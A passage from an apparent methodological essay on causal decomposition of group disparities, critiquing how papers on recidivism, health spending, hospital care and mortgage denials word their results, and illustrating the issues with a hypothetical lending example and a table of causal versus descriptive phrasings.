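| 20 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −2.4 |

Using the values for family wealth, w = 10 and δ = 50 points, gives the correct 2.0. To reduce the estimate to zero, an advantage that is 50 points more common among graduates would have to add 20 to pay, which is more than the average pay of group 0. Whether that is believable depends on what we know about pay in that society. Comparing the hidden advantage with measured ones can help us judge. If no measured characteristic comes close to the required strength, an unmeasured one would have to be much stronger than any of them.

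This kind of analysis addresses hidden common causes of the mediator and the outcome, but it cannot make a vague intervention precise. Whatever the values of w and δ, "more education" could still mean a better school, another year in the same school or a certificate.

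## How authors word their results, and which wordings hold

Most readers see a pathway component in an abstract, caption or policy recommendation, where authors seldom repeat the assumptions behind it. Many recent papers include a disclaimer about race or sex but use wording elsewhere that contradicts it.

### Disclaimers and the text around them

Fernandes Machado and colleagues are unusually explicit in writing that, unless further assumptions can be justified, "we do not claim identification of a causal effect of ...". But elsewhere they assume that A is exogenous, and they caption their table of COMPAS results "Estimated average causal effects for COMPAS". They call the same analysis a "distributional decomposition" in the caption of the accompanying figure. They also refer to the non-white defendants as the "untreated group", as if being White were a treatment.

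The causal wording probably carried over from the paper's method, which is for treatments in general, including randomized ones. But a reader who turns straight to the table will find six estimates presented as the causal effect of race on reoffending.

Their discussion of the results also weakens the disclaimer by saying that readers should take the decomposition as distributional "in the presence of unobserved confounding between race and the mediators". This suggests that measuring enough background variables would make it causal. But the attribute reading would still need a well-defined change in race and an unconfounded relation between the mediators and the outcome.

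Ou and colleagues are more consistent about race. They describe the arrows from race in their graph as "shorthand for differences associated with this social position", meaning a position shaped by discrimination, segregation and policy. Their wording is less careful about the mediators. Within one paragraph, they define a mediator's component as the reduction in disparity that "would result" from shifting the mediator, then switch to a purely descriptive definition, the extent to which disparities "are associated with" differences in the mediator.

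Their policy conclusions depend on the mediator reading. They recommend investing in education, job training, income support and wider insurance coverage, and say their analysis can help target "the root causes of disparities". They also call sensitivity analyses for unmeasured confounding essential, but leave them to future work. The policy conclusions need those analyses, although a purely descriptive component would not, because confounding can't make a description false.

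One recommendation doesn't follow even from the mediator reading. Ou and colleagues write that a large health status component suggests that "improving chronic disease management and physical health may help reduce inequities". But their component is above 1 for Hispanic adults because White adults' distribution of health status is associated with higher spending, and respondents who reported better health spent less. Making Hispanic adults healthier would probably lower their spending and widen the spending gap. It would still be worth doing, but for reasons other than the results in the table.

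Ou and colleagues also suggest that this component may reflect "biological, dietary, or other inherent group differences". This suggestion is hard to reconcile with their statement that they do not interpret race as "an inherent or manipulable causal attribute", and nothing in the decomposition supports it.

Saarela and Karvanen use hospital care as a running example, where the outcome could be whether a patient gets timely treatment. They divide the outcome's variance among the patient's sociodemographic group, clinical condition, hospital and a remainder. In their discussion, they call the group's component a "pathway-structured disparity contrast" and say it is not the effect of an intervention that changes group membership. But its formula still contains an intervention on the group, written do(Z), and they earlier describe the component as variation "under interventions on Z".

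The label is also vague about what the component measures. A variance has no sign, so the component does not show which group gets worse care, and it can be close to zero even when groups are treated differently. In the simulations, the group component was essentially zero with group placed first, because the pathways were set up to cancel, and 7–8% of the total variance with clinical condition placed first. "Group membership explains none of the variation" would be correct for the first order, but many readers would take it to mean that patients in the same clinical condition got equal care.

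A more useful idea in the same paper is to judge each component separately. Suppose an unrecorded factor affects both patients' clinical condition and whether they get timely treatment, but affects the choice of hospital only through clinical condition. The hospital component can then still be read causally, but the clinical condition component cannot. An author could write "effect" in the table row for hospital and "association" in the row for clinical condition, which would tell readers more than a single disclaimer for the whole table.

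### Taking no side on race

Park, Kang and colleagues (2022) write in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* that causal decomposition "does not contribute to the argument" over whether race and gender can have a causal interpretation. They ask how much of the difference in heart health between Black women and White men would disappear if Black women had White men's distribution of education. They find it "somewhat strange" to ask what education each Black woman would have had as a White man, as the natural indirect effect requires.

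They keep causal language for education, but say openly that the assumptions behind it, including ignorability and overlap, are strong.

Even so, they describe childhood poverty and abuse as "the effects of race-gender status". They don't need this claim, since their method only requires measuring and adjusting for these conditions. They could have written "childhood conditions that differ between the groups" instead.

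### Papers that report effects outright

Berarducci and colleagues describe a table of results in its title as a decomposition of "the effect of gender on income". Their two analyses of the Adult data led them to opposite conclusions about that effect. They qualify their finding that gender has an effect with the phrase "Under the adopted causal assumptions", but this helps only readers who can judge those assumptions. Their software is meant to let non-experts run such analyses with little input and get a report written by a language model.

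Another example treats a student's address as a mediator between gender and the number of failures, which assumes that gender can affect where a student lives. If a report stated this assumption plainly, a non-expert could accept or reject it, which a general reference to causal assumptions does not allow.

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) makes a stronger claim about credit decisions, including those lenders make with machine learning. It analyzes 89,465 mortgage applications from New York State in 2022, in which the racial gap in denials was 7.9 percentage points. It attributes about 77% of the gap to applicants' finances and calls the other 23% "a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination". It also equates the direct part with disparate treatment, the legal term for intentional discrimination.

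Rajamanickam places the loan's purpose and the year of application before race, and income and debt after it. It is hard to say which change in race this ordering describes. A change in the lender's perception of race could come after the choice of a loan, but the applicant's income and debt are already settled by then. A change in race at birth could affect income and debt, but it would come before the loan.

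The claim of a lower bound also fails. Rajamanickam says the method works even when unmeasured factors affect both applicants' finances and lenders' decisions. But the proof assumes that applicants with a given level of debt show what would happen if everyone had that debt, and such factors generally make that assumption false.

In a made-up example of the problem, half of each racial group has family assets that lenders can see but the dataset omits. Lenders deny 10% of applicants with assets and 40% of those without, whatever their race or debt. Assets also make it easier to borrow. Among White applicants, half of those with assets and none of those without have high debt. Among Black applicants, all of those with assets and half of those without have high debt.

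| | Share with high debt | Denied, low debt | Denied, high debt | Denied overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 25% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Black applicants | 75% | 40% | 20% | 25% |

At either level of debt, lenders deny Black applicants 10 points more often than White applicants, because fewer Black applicants have assets. The formula therefore gives 10 points of direct discrimination and an indirect part of −10, which cancel. This case satisfies the paper's stated assumptions, so the method would report a "lower bound" of 10 points of discrimination even though the true direct effect is zero.

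The result supports saying that a gap of about 1.8 points remains between Black applicants and others with similar recorded finances and loans. It doesn't show that lenders in New York treated applicants equally, because the 23% could be mostly discrimination, and the true figure could be higher.

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

The same few words cause most of the trouble:

| Wording | What readers will probably take it to mean | What it needs |
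|---|---|---|
| "The effect of race through income" | Changing race would change income and, through it, the outcome | A defined change in race, and no unmeasured confounding of race or income |
| "Race influences income" | Race is a cause of income | A defined change in race, and no unmeasured confounding of race and income |
| "Income is a key driver of the gap" | Changing incomes would change the gap | A defined change in income, and no unmeasured confounding of income and outcome |
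| "The pathway through income" | Income passes on a difference that began with race | A correct causal graph, unless the authors use "pathway" only as a name for a term in a formula |
| "The part associated with differences in income" | The groups' observed incomes account for this much in the calculation | Overlap, accurate estimates and a stated order of replacement |

Authors have good reasons to keep causal vocabulary. Someone deciding whether to expand insurance is asking a causal question, and "associated with" doesn't answer it. Cautious wording can also hide assumptions. If authors call a result descriptive, reviewers have little reason to ask about confounding, even when they end by recommending a policy. Park and colleagues openly claim an effect of education, so they have to defend it, and most of their paper is about how hidden confounding could change the result.

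Causal wording is hardest to defend when it names the attribute itself as the cause. "The effect of race" can suggest that something about the members of a group causes their worse outcomes, when the authors may mean how other people and institutions treat them. Calling the unexplained part of a disparity "disparate treatment" can also imply discrimination that the analysis has not shown. Disclaimers are easily lost when other people copy a table or quote an abstract.

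Replacing "race" with "racism" is sometimes better, because we can describe and perhaps change discrimination by a lender or a hospital. But it also makes a new claim. Ou and colleagues offer structural racism and unmeasured mediators as plausible explanations of their outcome-attributed part, and we cannot use the decomposition to distinguish between these explanations.

A disclaimer is enough if the authors don't later rely on the claim they disclaimed. Authors who say that race is not a treatment can still claim an effect of insurance, provided they defend that effect. But the disclaimer doesn't help if a caption still reports effects of race, and it doesn't support a recommendation about a mediator. The word "pathway" is probably harmless if the authors define it, but "component" would usually work just as well.

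### One number under three readings

The insurance component for White and Hispanic adults in 2009 was 1.265. Ou and colleagues write that aligning Hispanic adults' coverage with that of White adults "would raise" typical spending by this factor. Here is the descriptive version:

> When we replace Hispanic adults' insurance rates with those of White adults who have the same covariates and socioeconomic status, and keep the other patterns observed among Hispanic adults, the standardized scaled geometric mean of yearly spending in dollars is 1.265 times as high.

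This wording is clumsy because it has to specify the unit and the order of the mediators, which both affect the number. It requires overlap and accurate statistical models, but no assumption about what insurance does. To apply it to American adults generally, we must also assume that the people excluded for missing answers were similar to the rest, and we must leave out people in prisons and long-term care, whom the survey does not cover.

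The mediator version is closer to what Ou and colleagues wrote:

> If a programme had given Hispanic adults the insurance rates of White adults with the same covariates and socioeconomic status, their scaled geometric mean of spending would have been 1.265 times as high.

We also need to know what kind of insurance the programme would provide. And we must assume that, among Hispanic adults with the same covariates and socioeconomic status, nothing unmeasured affects both coverage and spending. This is doubtful, because people who expect to need care have more reason to get insurance, and immigration status can affect both a person's eligibility and their willingness to see a doctor. Either could make the estimate of 1.265 too high.

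The word "their" could also mislead, because the estimate is standardized by age and the factor for Hispanic adults at their actual ages could differ.

This version doesn't require health behaviours or health status to be unconfounded with spending. Both come after insurance in the assumed order, and the formula for this component averages over them. The formula depends only on how spending varies with insurance among people with the same covariates and socioeconomic status.

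The attribute version makes a much larger claim:

> If Hispanic adults had kept their socioeconomic status but had the insurance they would have had as White adults, their scaled geometric mean of spending would have been 1.265 times as high.

To defend this, we would have to say what "as White adults" changes, including whether it would make a Hispanic noncitizen a citizen, since citizenship can determine eligibility for public insurance. We would also have to assume that the covariates account for every common cause of ethnicity, insurance and spending, and that ethnicity affects none of those covariates. But the covariates include region, marriage and family poverty, which ethnicity could affect under many definitions. We would also have to assume that socioeconomic status and insurance share no unmeasured causes, because we would be using White adults' coverage at each socioeconomic level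 to predict what Hispanic adults at that level would have had.

The descriptive sentence holds, apart from ordinary estimation error. The mediator sentence is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study does not show how much hidden confounding would overturn it. Nothing in the study supports the attribute sentence.

### Questions to ask of a decomposition table

- *What would change?* It could be a person's race, a lender's perception of it, a mediator, or only the weights in an average. If only the weights change, "would reduce the gap" is too strong.
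- *In whom?* Fernandes Machado and colleagues calculate their effects for non-white defendants only. Rajamanickam's data cover people who applied for a mortgage, so they miss anyone whom a lender discouraged from applying.
- *By what means?* A public insurance plan and a job with health benefits both count as coverage in the data, but the job also brings a wage, so the two could change spending by different amounts.
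- *What do the authors assume is unconfounded, and how wrong could they be?* A statement about race doesn't answer this for the mediator. Park and colleagues recommend reporting a "robustness value", the smallest strength of a hidden confounder that would change the finding if it were equally related to the mediator and the outcome. Readers can then ask whether a confounder they have in mind, such as immigration status, could be that strong.
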